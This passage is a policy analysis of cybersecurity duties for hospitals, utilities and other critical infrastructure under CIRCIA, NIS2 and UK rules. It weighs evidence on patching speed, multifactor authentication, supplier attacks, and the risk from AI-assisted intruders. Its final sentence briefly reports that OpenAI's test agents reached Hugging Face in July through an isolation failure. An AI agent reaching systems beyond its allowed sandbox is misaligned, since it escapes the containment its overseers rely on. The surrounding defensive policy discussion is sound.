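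The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) passed in 2022 but has no effect on operators until CISA finishes a rule. CISA missed the legal deadline, and a shutdown of its parent department caused further delay, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* notes that Congress fixed the reporting deadlines in the act but left open who has to report. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the White House was still reviewing the rule in November.

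The hypothetical hospital's duties depend on where it is. In Germany or France it would be large enough to count as essential, and a regulator could fine it for leaving the portal unfixed for three weeks. In England the 2018 regulations would probably cover the trust that runs it. In the United States, the 2024 draft of the CIRCIA rule would require any hospital with 100 or more beds to report a serious break-in, but the act would not require it to fix the portal beforehand. The hospital's security duties there come from patient privacy rules. Other American sectors have their own rules. For example, the electricity grid's standard gives operators 35 days to assess each security fix and another 35 to install it or write a plan.

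### Do these duties reduce intrusions?

The most quoted evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a British certificate that requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user accounts and protection against malware. The British government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Certification is mostly voluntary, though, and firms that apply are likely to be better run than those that don't. They may also have fewer old systems or do less business that attracts criminals.

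Suppose, with invented numbers, that uncertified firms make 10 claims per 1,000 policies and certified firms make 0.8, which is 92% fewer. If the certified firms would have made 3 without the certificate, because they were already careful, the certificate itself cut claims by 73%. If they would have made 1, it cut claims by 20%. The published percentage is consistent with either effect.

St James's Place, a British wealth manager, required the roughly 2,800 small firms that sell its services to get Cyber Essentials Plus, the version of the certification in which an outside assessor tests the controls. It reported 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. This drop is harder to explain by self-selection, because careless firms had to take part along with careful ones. But the comparison has no control group, and the wealth manager may have given the firms other help at the same time.

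*Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (Such et al., 2019) tested the five controls more directly. The study took 200 known vulnerabilities, checked how each would affect real small firms' networks with and without the controls, and found that the controls would stop or weaken most attacks that use common tools over the internet. Comparing the same networks avoids self-selection. However, the study assumes that staff apply the controls properly, and it predates AI agents that search for any remaining mistakes.

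Insurers have useful data on individual measures. In 2023, Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, compared its clients' security questionnaires with their later claims. Clients that fixed serious flaws within seven days were about half as likely to suffer an incident as those that didn't, but only 24% were that fast. The fast clients had probably spent more on other protections too.

Evaluations of the laws mostly measure compliance. A British government review in 2022 found that the 2018 regulations had led just over half of the operators they covered to update or strengthen their policies. The European Commission forecast that NIS2 would save €11.3 billion in incident costs over ten years, but it made that forecast when it proposed the directive, before any savings could be measured.

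Research on American hospitals suggests that legal pressure works less well than voluntary effort. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that health care organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures later, but that the benefit was smaller when outside requirements had prompted the investment. This may be because an organisation that buys a product to satisfy an inspector puts less effort into using it. Self-selection could also explain the result, since organisations that invest without being told to are likely to be better run.

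There is a stronger study of breach reporting. American states passed laws at different times requiring companies to tell customers about stolen data. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states before and after these laws and found that they cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. Companies did not choose when their state passed its law, so self-selection is an unlikely explanation. But identity theft may have fallen because warned customers protected their accounts, not because fewer intruders got in.

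Researchers could study NIS2 in a similar way. Its duties generally start at 50 staff, so researchers could compare intrusions at firms with 45 staff and firms with 55, which should otherwise be much alike. They could also compare countries that adopted the directive early with those that adopted it late. Insurance claims would work as data, and so might reports under European privacy law, which applies to firms of every size. Reports under NIS2 itself would not work, because firms it doesn't cover don't make them.

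### Patching in hours

In December, after AISI's Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. KBY Technologies reported that the agency thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into the networks of some British companies, particularly those that did not meet Cyber Essentials or the agency's stricter framework for essential services. The NCSC cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It expected open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027.

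Existing duties allow far more time than the NCSC advises. Cyber Essentials requires fixes for critical and high-risk flaws within 14 days, which was also Directive 22-01's default for newer flaws. NIS2 sets no fixed deadline. A hospital could hold a valid Cyber Essentials certificate and still patch on a schedule that the NCSC considers too slow.

An invented example illustrates how much a faster attacker changes the value of a deadline. Suppose an unfixed portal has a 2% chance each day of a successful attack:

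| Time until the hospital installs the fix | Chance of a break-in at 2% a day | Chance of a break-in at 6% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 6% |
| 14 days | 25% | 58% |
| 55 days | 67% | 97% |

If the chance of a break-in is 2% a day, fixing flaws in 14 days instead of 55 prevents most break-ins. If AI triples that daily chance, a hospital that meets the 14-day deadline is more likely than not to be broken into. Verizon's 2024 study of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on CISA's list, so the bottom row is not an extreme case.

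Reducing exposure avoids some of this race. If the hospital puts the portal behind a separate staff login, most attackers can't reach the flaw. The NCSC suggests this for many systems, and wants organisations to replace or disconnect any internet-facing system that they cannot scan, fix or monitor. Until they do, it says, they should assume that an intruder may already be inside. It also considers a risk assessment from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. This is a problem for laws that let an operator use its own assessment to decide what is proportionate.

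### Stolen passwords and automatic containment

Fixing software flaws does not stop an intruder who has a working password. In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to break into Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American health care. They entered through a remote-access service that did not require a second proof of identity. The breach exposed data about roughly 190 million people, and many hospitals and clinics went unpaid for weeks. American patient-privacy rules applied to the company but did not explicitly require this second check.

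*How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (Meyer et al., Microsoft, 2023) estimates that requiring multifactor authentication cut the risk of account takeover by more than 99%, and by 98.6% when the password had already leaked. Microsoft sells such login systems, and customers who turn them on may be more careful in other ways, so the true effect may be smaller, but it is probably still large. The NCSC prefers passkeys, which replace the password with a secret stored on the user's device, leaving no password to steal.

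Limiting what each account can do reduces the damage when an attacker gets in. A nurse's login should open patient records but not the backups, and the account that manages the backups should not work from an ordinary office computer. Security specialists call this approach "zero trust", because the network checks each request instead of trusting whoever is already inside. GAO's *Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026, found that US agencies still needed to fully address federal guidance on zero trust. NIS2 requires access controls and, where appropriate, stronger logins, but leaves the details to the operator.

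The remaining protection is to contain an attack quickly once it is detected. Some ARTEX intruders controlled a powerful account within three hours, less time than a night shift lasts. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks to infrastructure, proposes judging security partly by the time from detecting an attack to containing it. None of the three laws limits that time. A regulator could require, for instance, that an operator be able to suspend a suspicious administrator's account within 15 minutes at any hour. A large hospital could do this with its own staff or with software, and a small one could share a monitoring service with neighbouring hospitals.

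Shared services also create a risk, because a company that monitors fifty hospitals usually has accounts with broad access at all of them. The British bill would regulate medium and large IT service firms partly for this reason.

### Who is not covered

NIS2 does not list legal services among its 18 sectors, so a law firm that holds patient records for a hospital's negligence cases has no duty under it, whatever the firm's size. European privacy law requires the firm to protect personal data, but a regulator is unlikely to inspect it before something goes wrong. If the hospital is well defended, a criminal can steal many of the same records from the law firm.

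Attacks on suppliers can do even more harm. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, forced them to postpone more than 10,000 appointments and 1,700 operations. One hospital trust later found that the disruption had contributed to a patient's death. The trusts' own security duties did not stop the attack on their supplier's network. The British bill would let regulators designate such a supplier as critical and regulate it directly. NIS2 instead makes operators check their suppliers' security, which may reach more companies but depends on a hospital's purchasing staff knowing what to ask. A ten-person software firm may also receive a different security questionnaire from each customer.

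### Old equipment and small budgets

In July 2026 attackers changed the passwords on industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves, at American water utilities. This disconnected the controllers and disrupted the utilities. GAO cites the attack as an example of the growing threat to such devices. Patching deadlines would do little to protect this kind of equipment, which often runs for decades. Thapa and colleagues write that operators struggle to secure it because the service can't stop, there is little time to test changes, and old machines connect to newer networks they weren't designed for.

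A duty for industrial equipment therefore has to concentrate on isolation. Operators can take controllers off the public internet, change default passwords and make sure staff can run the pumps by hand. *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reports that a coalition has urged CISA to issue a binding directive on federal agencies' industrial equipment. Such a directive would not bind a town's water utility, and it would have the same enforcement problem as the others.

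The most direct attempt to regulate cybersecurity at American water utilities failed over cost and legal authority. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states sued, joined by water utility associations, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers and that small systems could not afford the work. A court suspended the requirement in July, and the agency withdrew it in October. Many rural utilities have a handful of employees and no computer security staff, and a fine would reduce the budget that has to pay for the repairs.

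The US health department estimated in a January 2025 proposal that stricter security rules would cost the health sector about $9 billion in the first year. Stricter security may also harm patients. *Data Breach Remediation Efforts and Their Implications for Hospital Quality* (Choi, Johnson and Lehmann, 2019) found that after a data breach, hospitals took up to 2.7 minutes longer to give patients with suspected heart attacks a heart-rhythm test. Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack rose by up to 0.36 percentage points. The researchers suspected that new security steps were slowing doctors down, though other disruption from the breach may have contributed. Letting nurses log in with a badge in two seconds is safer for patients than requiring a code that takes thirty seconds.

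The NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes Britain's exposure partly to "tech on the cheap". If that is right, a security duty without funding will leave many operators breaking the law and few replacing their old systems. Governments could pay for replacements or shared monitoring at the smallest utilities and hospitals, and fine only organisations that can afford to comply.

### Outages from hurried patching

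Installing updates quickly can also disrupt a service without any attack. In July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and locking doctors out of patient records. It was an update to security software rather than a fix for a flaw, but it spread widely because customers' machines installed it automatically and almost immediately.

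The pressure to install security fixes quickly is growing because there are so many more of them. Horne said that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

How quickly an operator should install a fix depends on the system. Suppose that installing a fix without testing has a 1% chance of causing a one-day outage, so the expected loss is 0.01 days. Under the invented figures above, if the hospital spends two weeks testing a fix for its exposed portal, it has a 25% chance of a break-in during that time. If a break-in causes 21 days of disruption, the expected loss from waiting is about five days, so installing the fix immediately is better. For an internal system with only a 0.02% chance of attack in those two weeks,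 the expected loss from waiting is about 0.004 days, so testing first is better. CISA's new directive similarly speeds up some fixes and defers others. A duty could also accept temporary measures, such as disconnecting the portal overnight, as compliance and let operators update a few machines before the rest.

### Reports and warnings that nobody acts on

Under CIRCIA, CISA must promptly review reports of continuing threats and pass on anonymised warnings with advice on defence. California's AI law has no such requirement. But many organisations don't act on CISA's warnings. In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 warnings to organisations with systems exposed to flaws used by ransomware groups. The organisations fixed, protected or disconnected the system in 852 cases (49%), which is a good result for emails with no legal force.

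Writing incident reports takes time when victims have little to spare. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* says that one incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the final CIRCIA rule would fit in with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A single form that software forwards to every agency would free staff to deal with the intruder.

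CISA also has to process the reports it receives, and it lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. However, it has made reports easier to compare. According to Mascellino, its voluntary form now collects details of the attack in terms of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An analyst could therefore notice if ten hospitals described the same pattern in one week.

Companies can also warn one another directly, but Congress has let their legal protection for doing so, under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, become unreliable. The law lapsed on 1 October 2025, and in November Congress revived it only until the end of January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators were again asking for a ten-year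 renewal in November 2026, this time citing threats from AI. A company lawyer who isn't sure the protection will exist next month may advise waiting, but a warning about an attack that takes three hours has to go out immediately.

But legal protection does not guarantee that companies will share useful information. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators passing through CISA's automated sharing system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the law was in force. Most of the fall came after one large contributor stopped sharing. Congress could renew the law and require CISA to publish how quickly it passes on warnings and how many recipients act on them.

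### AI companies as critical infrastructure

AI developers could also be victims, since spies or criminals may want to steal their models' weights. In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the US government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the existing 16, with CISA as the lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the sector would include leading models and their weights, data centres and chips. The group argued that because so many other sectors depend on a few models, one attack could spread across several sectors.

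Designation as critical infrastructure mainly gives companies access to free security services, assistance after a break-in and faster intelligence about threats. These would be worth more to a small data-centre operator than to OpenAI or Google, which have large security teams. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that leading models would probably count as critical infrastructure one day, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicted that departments would fight over which of them would lead.

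Designating AI as critical infrastructure could bring more AI companies under CIRCIA, which applies to organisations in designated sectors. A developer might then have to report a theft of its model's weights within 72 hours even if nobody had been hurt, which the state AI laws do not require. But designation would not by itself require companies to secure anything, and a reporting duty would not have fixed the isolation failure that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face in July. To prevent that kind of intrusion, Congress would have to attach security duties to the designation, including a duty to keep test agents off the internet.
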